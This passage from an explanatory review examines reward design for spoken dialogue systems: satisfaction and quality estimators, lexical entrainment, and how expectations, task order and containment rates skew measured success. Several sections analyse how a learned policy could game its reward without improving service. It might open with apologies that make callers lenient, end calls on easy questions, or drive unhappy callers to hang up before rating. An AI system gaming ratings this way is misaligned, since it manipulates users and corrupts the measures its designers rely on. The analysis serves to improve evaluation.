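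All three rewards led to about the same success rate. Workers were slightly more satisfied with the policies trained on estimated quality than with those trained on success. Their ratings are better evidence than the simulations because they did not come from the estimator. But the gain was small, there were only two policies per reward, and the researchers report no significance test. The Cambridge restaurant guide was also the domain where policies had succeeded most often in simulation, so there was less room for a quality reward to do harm.

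The policies trained on workers' own ratings had similar success and slightly higher satisfaction still. So when users are willing to give ratings, this trial offers no reason to replace those ratings with an estimate. The estimator is more useful for a public service, whose callers have no assigned task and may not want to answer questions.

### Combining success and quality

For noisy conditions, Ultes and colleagues proposed combining success and satisfaction in one reward. This would again require knowing or estimating whether the task had succeeded, and someone would have to choose the weights. In the hotel example, weighting the two formulas equally would still give the policy trained on quality the higher score, 5.6 points to 4.9. The other policy would score higher only if the success formula had more than about 64 per cent of the weight.

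*Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for choosing such weights the same year and applied it to success and dialogue length. The weights, w, are an input to the policy, so the value of an action changes from Q(b, a) to Q(b, a, w), and a team doesn't have to train a separate policy for every pair of weights. Each training dialogue uses randomly chosen weights. The researchers can then test one trained policy with many different weights and plot its success and dialogue length for each.

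Before weighting, success is worth 40 points and each turn subtracts 2. A weight of 0.6 on success leaves 0.4 for length, so success earns 24 points and each turn subtracts 0.8, the same trade-off as 30 points for success and 1 off per turn. This analysis took 3,000 simulated dialogues per guide, compared with 9,000 for separate policies. The researchers chose weights by looking at the curves, then trained new policies with those weights at a 15 per cent error rate.

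| Guide | Chosen reward for success | Tasks completed, reward of 20 | Turns, reward of 20 | Tasks completed, chosen reward | Turns, chosen reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 88.8% | 6.4 | 86.2% | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 75.1% | 8.1 | 79.8% | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 62.4% | 8.5 | 65.7% | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 66.7% | 8.0 | 69.4% | 8.0 |
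| Televisions | 30 | 75.7% | 7.4 | 80.5% | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 47 | 44.6% | 7.5 | 54.6% | 8.7 |

All the differences in success are significant. The customary reward of 20 points for success was too low for five of the six guides, at least if the aim is to complete more tasks. With 47 points instead of 20, a laptop guide should ask another question if the answer raises the chance of success by just over two percentage points, rather than five. For Cambridge restaurants, the method produced a lower reward for success and a worse policy. The researchers suggest that a minimum weight on success would have prevented this.

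The same method could in principle balance success, length and estimated quality, but it shows only the results of each set of weights. PARADISE used ratings to estimate how much an extra turn matters to callers, whereas here the researchers decided this themselves from the curves.

### What callers can still change

With an interaction-quality estimator, the caller's opinion no longer sets the reward. In the earlier train example, a warning that the service often makes mistakes raised the rating because callers became more lenient. That leniency would not affect the estimator's score, since none of its inputs records what the caller expected. The estimator applies the standards that the students applied to calls from 2006. In terms of S = g(q, u), a system can no longer raise its reward by changing only what callers expect.

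The way callers speak still strongly affects the estimated score, because most of the inputs describe how well the recogniser copes with their speech. If the system persuades callers to give one-word answers, confidence rises and rejections and repeated questions fall, which would normally raise the score. The callers may well benefit too, if the system understands them correctly. But the estimator can't detect whether a confident recognition was right, or whether the caller found it tiresome to speak that way.

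The scoring rules also allow the score to rise by two points in one turn, twice the usual limit, if the caller adapts and gets the desired result. The stated reason is that such a caller "realizes that he caused the poor Interaction Quality by himself". In the Let's Go call about the airport bus, the system asked for shorter answers because it couldn't understand long ones. If the caller had complied and been understood, the students could have raised the score by two points, even though the recogniser was at fault. In the 2017 reward, two points at the end of a call are worth as much as ten fewer turns.

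The simulations could not show whether a policy had learned to do this, because their error rate was fixed. People can adapt, but the policies in the 2017 trial chose only general actions, such as asking, confirming and informing, and did not control the wording of the prompts. The policies could still influence how people spoke by choosing which question to ask.

### Estimators built on language models

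Recent estimators, such as the one in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), use language models, which can read the conversation itself. Given a transcript, such a model could detect that a caller asked about Sunday but got an answer about Monday, which the 16 inputs would not show. It would still miss the error if the recogniser that caused it also produced the transcript.

An estimator that reads the text can also take task success into account, and the one in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) does so by definition. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) measures satisfaction and task success separately, so a drop in task success like the one in the hotel guide would still show.

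Other recent work, including Meta's model of heart reactions and *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), has returned to users' own reactions. These can reveal preferences that an outside observer would miss. But a system can also earn a better score by changing what its users expect, which expert scoring had prevented.

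## Shaping how users speak through prompts and word choice

ELVIS's reward formula and the interaction-quality estimators both give higher scores to calls in which the recogniser works well. Designers could raise those scores by improving the recogniser or by encouraging callers to use wording it already handled well. They could easily do the latter through the system's prompts, because people in conversation tend to pick up each other's words, a habit psychologists call lexical entrainment. If an automated train enquiry line asks "Which city are you leaving from?", some callers who would otherwise have said "I need to get out of York" will answer "leaving from York", which is easier to anticipate.

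In theory, the prompt changes the caller's wording, which improves recognition, so more callers get the right trains and give higher ratings. Researchers have measured parts of this chain in different experiments, but none described here measured all four steps on the same calls.

### Why callers' words vary and then converge

*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) describes the problem that made entrainment attractive to designers. Furnas and colleagues found in the 1980s that two people naming the same computer command chose the same word only 7 to 18 per cent of the time. To remove a file, one person might try "delete" and another "erase", "kill" or "trash". Accepting synonyms created a new problem, because people also use the same word for different things. With 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15 per cent of the time.

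Within a single conversation, wording varies much less. Brennan and Clark asked pairs of people who could not see each other to arrange matching sets of picture cards in the same order. When a set contained several fish, speakers needed a label such as "the rainbow fish". In a later set with only one fish, "fish" would have been enough, but speakers kept their earlier, longer labels for the target pictures 46 to 52 per cent of the time. They were more likely to return to the short word with a new partner. Brennan proposes that two speakers agree on a way of seeing the object, and that the shared label marks the agreement.

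Brennan and other colleagues then tested whether people do the same with computers. Students typed or spoke questions to a database, while a hidden person played the system. If a student asked which college Aida attended, the system sometimes replied that the school Aida attended was Williams. At other times it first asked, "by college, do you mean school?"

| | Speech | Typing |
|---|---|---|
| Student adopts the system's word after it simply uses a different one | 58% | 37% |
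| Student adopts the system's word after it asks about the difference | 88% | 94% |

Students in the top row did not need to change words, because the system had understood "college" and answered the question. The effect weakened with time. In speech, students adopted the new word 87 per cent of the time if they mentioned the same thing again immediately, but 59 per cent of the time if they asked about other things first.

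The 58 per cent is close to the rate between people, but the motive may differ. Brennan cites Ohaeri's proposal that people copy a computer's words to avoid errors, because they expect it to be inflexible. Brennan advises designers to write prompts using only words the system can also recognise, and to use those words consistently.

### Teaching people a program's wording

*How to get people to say and type what computers can understand* (Zoltan-Ford, 1991) had earlier compared users' copying of a program's wording with stronger pressure to adopt it. Forty-eight adults from the Baltimore area, all inexperienced with computers, kept a company's inventory by working through 30 memos. An experimenter read or heard each message and entered the matching command, but the participants believed that the program understood ordinary English.

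Half the participants typed and half spoke. Some saw terse prompts such as "Enter, change or display product?", while others saw full sentences such as "Do you need to input, alter or retrieve an item?" The program accepted any wording from half of each group. From the rest, it accepted only messages in its own style. If a participant wrote "Display amount of red ashtrays presently on hand", it replied "Don't understand. Enter, change or display product?"

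The table gives the share of messages that matched the program's wording. For participants who had to match it, Zoltan-Ford counted only the first attempt at each task.

| Wording accepted | Style of prompts | Tasks 1–10 | Tasks 11–20 | Tasks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the program's | Terse | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Only the program's | Full sentences | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Any | Terse | 44% | 53% | 58% |
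| Any | Full sentences | 22% | 18% | 18% |

Error messages therefore shaped users' wording far more than example alone did. The figures in the last row are low partly because the count was strict and did not accept "I would like to enter a product" as a match for "I want to enter a product". Participants who were free to use any wording used the program's verb in 78 per cent of their messages. Speaking and typing gave similar results.

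Participants who had to learn to match the program's style sent an average of 10.5 messages that the program rejected, about 18 per cent of everything they sent. Many of them also stopped putting a whole request into one message. They wrote "Change product" and waited for prompts asking which product and what to change. The program had affected how much they tried to say at once, as well as their choice of words.

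Few participants seemed to mind. Both groups rated the program as easier, simpler and less threatening than they had rated computers in general beforehand. In interviews, participants who had to match its wording said that they had not felt hampered, and that people have to learn how to talk to a computer as they do with another person. But on the scale from satisfying to frustrating, only participants free to use any wording became more positive. That comparison is rough, since the first questionnaire was about computers in general and the second about this program. Zoltan-Ford concluded that designers could rely on people to adapt, but that the key to greater satisfaction was a program that could handle variety.

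### Prompts for Pittsburgh bus callers

Volunteers in a laboratory may try harder to cooperate with a system than people waiting for a bus. *Lexical and Syntactic Priming and Their Impact in Deployed Spoken Dialog Systems* (Stoyanchev and Stent, 2009) studied real callers to Let's Go, the Pittsburgh bus line whose calls the Ulm researchers scored. The study covered 2,184 calls over two months, during which the line used four sets of prompts. The table shows the destination prompts. The departure prompts varied in the same way, and the verb figures include both.

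| Question | Confirmation | Replies to confirmations that contain a verb | Replies to the question with a recognised place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are you going to? | Going to X, is this correct? | 15.7% | 72.2% |
| Where are you going to? | To X, is this correct? | 3.9% | 77.4% |
| What is the place of your arrival? | X, is this correct? | 6.4% | 74.5% |
| Where do you want to go to? | You want to go to X, is this correct? | 10.8% | 82.0% |

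Callers copied both the verbs in the prompts and their form. When the prompts used "leaving", 74.5 per cent of callers who used that verb said "leaving" rather than "leave", compared with 43 per cent when the prompts used "leave". These percentages come from only 3 per cent of all replies, because most callers gave just a place name or a short answer.

Stoyanchev and Stent also found that the system recognised significantly more places with the last set of prompts than with the first or third, and suggested that designers could word prompts to encourage speech that helps the task. Prompt wording evidently can matter, but callers copying verbs from the prompts is unlikely to be the main reason. With both the first and last sets, only about 2 per cent of replies to the questions contained a verb, which is too few to produce a gap of ten percentage points. The first two sets also differed by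 five points despite using the same question, although that difference could be due to chance. The wording may have affected something else, such as how clearly callers spoke or when they started.

The recognition measure is also generous, because it counts any place the recogniser returned as a success, even the wrong one. If a caller asked for Oakland and the recogniser returned Waterfront, that would still count.

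Other studies of the same bus line support the first step in the chain. Stoyanchev and Stent (2009), in *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog*, found that callers adopted the system's way of stating times, and that the effect depended partly on whether the system seemed to be adapting to them. Parent and Eskenazi (2010), in *Lexical entrainment of real users in the let's go spoken dialog system*, analysed a year of hand-transcribed calls, which avoids relying on the recogniser's output. When they then changed the system's vocabulary, callers' words changed too. Callers adopted everyday words more readily than rare or awkward ones.

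### Initiative in ELVIS and NJFun

The ELVIS experiment provides evidence on recognition and ratings, but not on wording. Under system initiative, ELVIS opened with "Say Read, Summarize, or say Help for more options" and then asked for one item at a time. Under mixed initiative, it said only that it had the caller's mail and then waited. The averages below come from training calls, in which ELVIS picked the style at random.

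| Average per training call | System initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Satisfaction | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| Prompts after the caller stayed silent | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Requests for help | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Caller's turns | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| Length in seconds | 339 | 296 |

With system initiative, callers had to speak more often and stay on the line longer, but they were less often unsure what to say. In Walker's sample dialogues, reaching the right message from Kim takes four utterances with system initiative and two with mixed initiative. Callers still rated system initiative higher, which suggests they thought knowing what to say was worth the longer calls.

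It is unclear how much of this came from shaping callers' speech, because Walker did not compare their wording under the two styles. After the ELVIS prompt "Which sender?", callers were likely to give just a name, but the recogniser also had a much smaller set of words to match, and either change would improve recognition.

Directive prompts could also raise the survey score directly. One of the nine questions was whether callers knew what they could say at each point, and a prompt that lists the options helps them answer yes. A one-point gain on this question would account for about a quarter of the 3.9-point difference, but Walker gives only the totals. Knowing what to say does benefit callers, but the survey had no question about whether the permitted phrases let them express what they wanted.

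Walker's reward formula did not penalize dialogue length, so the four or five extra turns each caller had to take did not lower the policy's reward.

Under the learned policy, the system told callers what to say only when they were choosing a command. When it could give them information directly, it did so rather than telling them what to say to hear each message or asking them how to summarise a folder.

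NJFun's learned policy opened with "How may I help you?" instead of "Please say an activity name or say 'list activities'". A training call reproduced by Singh and colleagues shows the problem with the directive opening. Asked for an activity name, the caller made a full request for a historic site in Stanhope that morning. NJFun's recognizer accepted only activities at that point and returned "zoo". The system took several more turns to correct the error, never obtained the town, and finally offered 11 historic sites from all over New Jersey, and the caller rated the call "bad".

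The learner's estimates for simple policies suggest that open questions paid off only with confirmation. Converted to completion rates, they are as follows:

| | Always confirms | Never confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks open questions | 66% | 53% |
| Always asks directive questions | 50% | 54% |

These predictions come from the same model that overestimated the learned policy's success, so the exact figures are unreliable. They may still explain why the learned policy combined an open start with careful checking. Callers could speak freely at first, and if the system failed to get the activity, it read out the nine types it recognized and asked them to choose one.

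ELVIS, trained with a satisfaction reward, became directive, and NJFun, trained with a success reward, became more open, but the rewards may not explain the difference because the tasks and speech recognisers also differed. NJFun needed three facts, which a user could easily give in one sentence, whereas ELVIS's callers had to navigate a set of commands. NJFun's recogniser was trained on examples of what users say, while ELVIS's relied on rules that listed the allowed utterances.

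Callers in both experiments were probably easier to understand than the public would have been, because written instructions had partly shaped their speech before the first prompt. ELVIS's callers read a list of hints for talking to the system before they phoned. NJFun's task descriptions used phrases such as "winetasting" and "historic sites", which callers then repeated to the system.

### Help or extra work for the user

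There is a good case that shaping callers' speech in this way is ordinary help. People constantly adjust their words to one another, usually without effort, and a caller loses nothing by saying "going" instead of "go". Directive prompts spare callers from guessing what a limited system can handle. Zoltan-Ford's participants accepted the arrangement when asked about it, and ELVIS's callers gave higher ratings to the style that told them what to say.

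The argument against shaping how users speak is that it makes them adapt to the machine's limits. A company can have every caller learn the few ways of asking that its recogniser already handles, instead of building one that handles more. Some of Zoltan-Ford's participants said they used the program's words because they were "afraid that it wouldn't work otherwise". That they didn't complain is weak evidence that the arrangement was good for them, since they expected little from computers and each had tried only one version.

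Seeing what people do when both wordings work helps show whether they adopt the system's word only because they think they have to. Many of Brennan's students switched to the system's word when nothing required it. More switched after the system queried their own word, but some of them probably thought they had to.

In *Nontrivial Lexical Convergence in a Geography-Themed Game*, Bergqvist, Manuvinakurike and colleagues (2020) left people free not to adopt the system's wording. Thirty-two Americans described countries on a map to an agent that a researcher secretly controlled. The agent understood every description, but for a few turns it asked questions in a different style from the player's. For example, if a player said that Austria was above Italy, it might ask whether the country was west of Hungary.

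| Style the agent introduced | Share of location words before | During | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, south, east, west | 15% | 53% | 65% |
| Left, right, above, below | 18% | 53% | 40% |
| "Borders" | 0% | 31% | 26% |
| "Next to" | 1% | 28% | 5% |

Players kept using compass directions and "borders", which suit a map, after the agent had stopped using them. They soon dropped "next to", and the rise in "left" and "right" was not significant at any stage. Bergqvist and colleagues interpret this as people accepting a word when it makes sense for the task and rejecting it when their own is better. They also found no significant increase in wrong descriptions, so the new words did not seem to cause more mistakes. The groups had only 6 to 10 people each, so the contrast between styles is tentative. Still, it suggests that a telephone system's wording can reasonably be considered helpful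 if callers keep using it when they are free to stop.

ELVIS and Zoltan-Ford's stricter program did not offer that freedom. A better test of such systems would record what callers wanted to ask, including requests that no prompt mentioned. If directive prompts lead callers to give up on these requests, recognition will improve because callers no longer say the difficult sentences. The log would contain only successful recognitions of simpler requests, so neither it nor an answer key written in advance would show that callers had given up on the others.

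Averages can also hide people whose speech doesn't adapt. They might have a strong accent, be learning the language, or answer in full sentences like the caller who wanted Stanhope. Suppose the invented train line starts asking callers to say only the name of a city, and restricts its recogniser to city names. As before, callers rate a call 5 if they get the right city and 1 if they don't.

| | Share of callers | Right city before | Right city after | Average rating before | Average rating after |
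|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers who adapt | 80% | 80% | 95% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Callers who don't | 20% | 80% | 60% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| All callers | 100% | 80% | 88% | 4.2 | 4.52 |

A learner rewarded for either satisfaction or success would adopt the new prompt because both averages rise, even though one caller in five now gets worse service. Singh and colleagues checked whether NJFun's performance depended on gender, on having English as a first language, or on experience with such systems. They found no significant differences, but all the callers were employees of the company that built NJFun. Walker does not break down the results for ELVIS's two styles by such user groups.

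For the systems in this history, the evidence mostly suggests that shaping how callers spoke helped them. The words were easy to learn, the recognisers were poor, and callers who got directive prompts were happier on average. But neither reward would have distinguished helping callers from getting them to do more of the work or ask for less.

### When the system does more of the adapting

Entrainment can also involve the system adopting the user's words. In 2013 Lopes and colleagues used rules to make a dialogue system do this, and more dialogues succeeded. Brennan had earlier suggested that a recogniser start a call with a large vocabulary, let the caller propose terms, and then narrow its expectations to the terms that the caller and system had settled on.

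Systems built on language models can handle far more varied wording, so their users have less need to find the right word, but they still change how they ask. *Show or Tell?* (2025) analyses 211,000 real queries to language models and separates the request from its context and from roles that users assign to the model. Early queries tended to consist of the request alone, while later ones combined it with more context. Users seem to have learned what gets a good answer, although records of ordinary use can't show whether the models' replies caused the change.

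Some designers of telephone systems are now trying to undo how earlier systems shaped callers' speech. In its design advice, Parloa, a company that sells voice agents, asks how systems can earn enough trust for callers to "speak naturally again". It recommends opening with a question in full, natural sentences, because callers are then more likely to answer in the same way. Zoltan-Ford tested the same technique with terse prompts, but Parloa's aim is to get callers to say more.

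## How expectations, framing and task order change the ratings

Wording that suits the recogniser improves the service itself, but ratings can also change while the service stays the same. A caller who expected to reach a person may rate a call 2 out of 5, while one who expected a touch-tone menu rates the same call 4. Expectation-disconfirmation theory, from marketing research, explains satisfaction as the result of comparing what people got with what they expected. In S = g(q, u), these effects belong to u, the state of the user, although several of the experiments below also changed q, the service.

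### Tutorials and practice

In 1998 Kamm, Litman and Walker gave some novices a web-based tutorial before they used a telephone system, which improved both their experience and their opinion of the system. According to Singh and colleagues, that work also suggested that novices perform about as well as experts after only two tasks. A higher rating after a tutorial therefore probably reflects, at least in part, a better interaction. To find out how much, researchers could play recordings of the same calls to people who had taken the tutorial and people who hadn't, so that any difference in ratings would come from judgement alone.

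Practice has similar effects. In *What Can I Say?*, Walker, Fromer and colleagues (1998) had 36 summer interns do three email tasks in a row with ELVIS, each using either system initiative or mixed initiative throughout. The researchers expected callers to prefer system initiative at first and mixed initiative by the third task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed initiative: recognition score | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
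| Mixed initiative: seconds | 332.6 | 302.8 | 232.8 |
| Mixed initiative: satisfaction | 23.7 | 22.7 | 24.4 |
| System initiative: recognition score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| System initiative: seconds | 321.7 | 345.9 | 318.2 |

With mixed initiative, the third call was 100 seconds shorter than the first. An easier task can't explain this, because calls with system initiative barely changed in length. Yet satisfaction rose by only 0.7 points, which was not significant, and stayed below the 27.2 for system initiative on the first task. Walker and colleagues suggest that callers care more about the quality of the interaction than about efficiency. The ratings are also consistent with callers becoming stricter as they learned what the system could do, so that their higher standards cancelled out a real improvement.

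One survey question, which asked how often callers knew what to say, measured their skill almost directly. In the 12-person trial reported in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, callers using mixed initiative rated this at 2.33 out of 5 on the first task and 3.67 on the third. With system initiative the rating rose only from 3.67 to 4.0, so about one point of the mixed-initiative gain seems to come from learning that style of dialogue. Callers could therefore add a point to the satisfaction total just by becoming more skilful.

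*Dialogos*, a paper on an Italian train timetable system of the same name, separates failures caused by callers from those caused by the system. Over three calls, callers' failures fell from 19.1 to 14.3 and then 12.0 per cent. The system's failures fell from 12.5 to 10.3 per cent, then rose to 16.8, partly because callers asked about cities missing from the database. Total failures therefore rose on the third call, though callers were still improving.

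A dialogue policy can teach callers during a call, as ELVIS did by listing the available commands. But ELVIS and NJFun received a separate reward for each call, so a policy that made callers' later calls easier by teaching them would have received no credit for it.

### Descriptions and promises

Jokinen and Hurtig tested the effect of changing only how a system was introduced. Their system, MUMS, ran on a handheld computer and helped people find public transport in Helsinki. Users could speak to it or tap a map with a pen. Seventeen people took a 15-minute course and then did identical tasks (Jokinen, 2007, *Usability in Location-Based Services*). The researchers told one group that MUMS was a speech system with a touch option, and the other that it was a touch system that could also talk. Everyone filled in the same form twice, once with what they expected and once with what they had experienced.

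The speech group was more likely to find the system slow, although its response time did not depend on how people entered a request. The touch group was happier with how often the system interpreted their input correctly, although speech recognition worked similarly for both groups. However, the touch group liked the map less than the speech group did and found it worse than expected. People seem to have been strictest about the feature that the introduction had presented as the main one.

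*User expectations and real experience on a multimodal interactive system* (Jokinen and Hurtig, 2006) reports significant differences among user groups. But each group had only eight or nine people, and Jokinen describes the differences without giving the scores. The introductions may also have changed how often people spoke or tapped, which would have changed the service they received.

In a later experiment, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) varied the metaphor used to introduce an AI agent, so that some people expected a competent partner and others an incompetent one. After using the agent, those who had expected an incompetent partner rated it as more usable and were keener to adopt it and cooperate with it.

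Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, found the opposite with language models. They had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing to an employer, and inventing funny acronyms. Each person first saw a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse model from the same family.

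People who saw an inflated description of a model initially rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.33 for an accurate description and 4.79 for a deflated one. After the tasks, ratings had fallen in the inflated group and risen in the deflated group, but a gap remained. The inflated group had used weaker models on average, because the best model could not be described as better than it was, nor the weakest as worse. The quality of the finished work depended on the model but not significantly on the description.

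How much a person's opinion changed was closely related to whether the model had met expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two questionnaires) and hardly at all to the quality of the work (−0.01 and 0.11). The second finding is less certain because another language model scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters. Scores this noisy can hide a real relationship. Users also judged for themselves whether the model had met expectations, so the first finding may partly reflect some people answering every question favourably.

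In both experiments, people who expected little revised their opinion upwards. Their final opinion was higher than that of people who had expected more in the 2020 experiment, but lower in the 2026 one. The 2026 descriptions used well-known model names and benchmark scores, which may have been harder to forget than the 2020 metaphors. These results don't show whether a designer should promise much or little, but a system trained with ratings as its reward could still try both and keep whichever scored higher.

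Not every description of a system changes how users feel about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a label disclosing that a chatbot was an AI. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it, but any effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot was smaller than 5.2 points out of 100. Most of them had probably already guessed that it was an AI, so the label didn't change what they expected.

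A telephone system can set expectations in its greeting, as in the earlier example of a train line that warns callers about its mistakes. A policy could therefore learn a greeting that lowers or raises expectations, but none of the experiments described here shows this happening. NJFun came closest, since it learned to open with "How may I help you?", which implies that it can understand almost anything, but its reward did not include callers' ratings.

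### Order and endings

People often judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one, a tendency psychologists call the peak–end rule. Suppose that someone calls the invented train line with three requests, and that they would rate the handling of one request 2, another 4 and the third 5. If the rating for the whole call is half the average and half the last moment, the order matters a great deal:

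| Order of the three requests | Average | Rating of the call |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2 | 3.67 | 0.5 × 3.67 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.83 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 3.67 | 0.5 × 3.67 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.33 |

The caller gets the same answers in either order, but a system that could choose the order would gain 1.5 points by handling the hardest request first and ending with an easy success.

There is little direct evidence for this in task dialogues. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, participants' answers about whether the model met their expectations predicted their change in opinion better for the last task than for the earlier ones. But everyone did the acronym task last, and it also left the most room for personal taste, so the result may have nothing to do with task order.

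There is better evidence that order within a conversation can matter. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) describes a chatbot that introduced itself either as a stranger who would forget the conversation or as a companion who would remember it. When it asked about emotions first, people felt more comfortable with the stranger. When it asked for facts first, that difference disappeared, and people enjoyed talking to the companion more and were more willing to continue. The researchers chose the introductions and the order, but a policy could choose both during a conversation.

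Whether a learner could gain from a good ending depends on its reward. ELVIS's formula used averages and totals for the whole call, so moving a misunderstanding from the end to the beginning would not have changed the score unless it also changed whether callers thought they had succeeded. The Ulm interaction-quality reward used only the score at the end of the dialogue, and ten of the estimator's 16 inputs described the current exchange or the last three. A policy might therefore make up for a bad call by ending with a few easy yes-or-no questions. Three such questions would increase the total reward if they raised the final quality score by more than 0.6. This too is possible but has not been observed. In the 2017 simulations, the quality reward made dialogues shorter in 16 of 18 comparisons, which suggests that policies were not generally adding questions.

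### The wording of the survey

The AT&T team tried to keep one call from affecting the rating of the next by including the words "in this conversation" in most of its nine questions, hoping that callers would not simply repeat their general opinion of ELVIS. But one question had callers compare ELVIS with their expectations, and another had them compare it with touch-tone voice mail. An apologetic greeting could raise the first rating without improving anything else, and callers with a poor voice mail system would presumably rate ELVIS higher on the second.

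Answers about pace depend on the exact question. In the 12-person trial, callers were more likely to find mixed initiative too slow than system initiative, although it needed an average of 15 user turns rather than 22 and took no longer overall. The researchers suggest that system initiative kept callers busy with small questions. With mixed initiative, a larger share of turns involved waiting for the email program, so callers may have judged the pace of each exchange correctly. Mixed initiative might have done better if the survey had asked whether the whole call took too long.

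Callers also found ELVIS harder to understand with mixed initiative, perhaps because its help messages were longer. The dialogue policy for who leads the conversation therefore affected how fast and clear callers found the service within a call, though the researchers had written both policies by hand.

### Recruited callers and real ones

Most satisfaction ratings in this history came from people recruited by researchers. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) tested how such people differ from the public when both use the same version of the Let's Go bus information line. The study compared 102 usable calls, made from a quiet room by 39 people recruited from the University of Pittsburgh, with 200 calls from the public over four days.

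The recruits used more words per turn, spoke faster and took more turns. The public interrupted more, asked for help more often and pressed more telephone keys. Two per cent of the recruits' opening turns contained only background noise, compared with 20 per cent of the public's. The recruits completed 80.7 per cent of their tasks and the public 67 per cent, although one of the recruits' three tasks required a change of bus, which the system didn't explicitly handle. A call counted as complete once the system had searched its database and reported a result, right or wrong. Ai and colleagues conclude that the recruits were more patient and tried harder.

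The study did not compare ratings, so it shows a difference in behaviour and completion, not in satisfaction. Ratings could differ in either direction. Recruits get better service and don't risk missing a bus, which should make them rate more generously, but members of the public who catch their bus may be more grateful.

Ratings also differ with users' experience. *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests* (Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen, 2006) compared laboratory tests of a bus timetable system with 30 months of real use. It found significant differences between the two, and between early and later use. A test with first-time users may therefore be a poor guide to regular callers. In *Mind the Style* (2026), frequent chatbot users were less likely to succeed at the task but more satisfied with the conversation, even after controlling for success. This is a correlation,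 and people who like chatbots presumably use them more.

A policy can influence which callers stay long enough to give a rating. Suppose that 60 callers in 100 would rate a call 5 and the other 40 would rate it 1, averaging 3.4. If 30 of the dissatisfied callers hang up before the rating question, the remaining ratings average 4.4. A learner that ignored unrated calls could therefore be rewarded for driving unhappy callers away. None of these studies reports a system that learned to do this, and counting a hang-up as a failure would remove the incentive.

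### Noise for an experimenter, opportunity for a learner

Experimenters knew about many of these effects and tried to keep them out of their comparisons. The AT&T team gave both groups of ELVIS callers the same web instructions. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes a field trial of Dialogos in which 500 first-time callers received the same single page of instructions. Ai and colleagues showed places on maps so that written task descriptions wouldn't influence their recruits' wording.

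Task order received less attention. Ai and colleagues surveyed 15 earlier studies and found that all but one gave people fixed tasks in a predefined order. A fixed order still allows a fair comparison of two groups, but it makes the effect of practice hard to separate from task difficulty, as in the NJFun experiment. Balancing the order solves this by having half the participants do task A first and half do task B first, so that each task benefits equally from practice.

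Differences between raters need other remedies. The Ulm researchers used expert raters instead of users. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* records each user's average score and the distribution of their scores from 1 to 5, then adjusts its estimates to match. *MemUse* (2026), a study of an AI diary companion, dropped nine of its 40 users because their ratings hardly varied, and two more because of the quality of what they wrote. It then converted the remaining ratings into z-scores for each user, so a 6 from someone who usually gives 6 counts as average.

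All these methods work well when the unwanted effect has nothing to do with the system's behaviour. The difficulty arises when the policy itself causes the effect. With the earlier split between service and judgement, the average rating of policy a is

average rating = Q(a) + J(a) + noise

where Q(a) is the rating by callers' original standards and J(a) is the policy's effect on their judgement. More calls reduce the noise but leave J(a) as it was.

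Suppose a plain policy on the train line has Q = 4.0 and J = 0. A second policy gives slightly worse service but opens with an apology that makes callers more lenient, so Q = 3.9 and J = 0.3. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. With 20 calls to each policy, the second gets the higher average rating about 70 per cent of the time. With 2,000 calls each, it almost always does, so a larger experiment makes the learner more likely to choose the worse service.

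Random assignment and identical instructions don't prevent this leniency, because they make callers alike before the call and the apology comes during it. Converting each user's ratings to z-scores doesn't prevent it either. That corrects for a person who always gives high marks, but not for a greeting that raises that person's marks in one session and is missing from the next. Of the remedies above, only expert scoring keeps callers' leniency out of the reward.

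Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding a model's identity from raters or measuring their expectations alongside the ratings. Either would help with expectations that advertising and reputation set before the call. To see how a spoken greeting changes expectations, researchers would have to ask about them before the call and again just after the greeting. They could also remove the greeting from recordings and have listeners rate the rest of the call by standards the greeting hasn't influenced.

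## Call containment as the target in commercial telephone systems

Companies that run telephone services have mostly optimised the containment rate, the share of calls that end without reaching a human agent. This measure doesn't use callers' ratings, so an apologetic greeting can't raise it by making callers more lenient. *One Year of Contender* (Suendermann and Pieraccini, 2012) describes commercial systems that may handle more than a million calls a week, for which only measures taken automatically from the logs are practical. It adds that the people responsible for such systems often insist on measures tied directly to savings.

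The containment rate still depends on callers' behavior. A caller who gets an answer and one who gives up both end the call without reaching an agent, so both count as contained.

### Contained, automated and resolved calls

The industry calls these systems interactive voice response (IVR) systems. An IVR system plays prompts, and the caller replies by pressing keys or speaking. Many offer only touch-tone menus, while others are spoken dialogue systems of the kind described so far.

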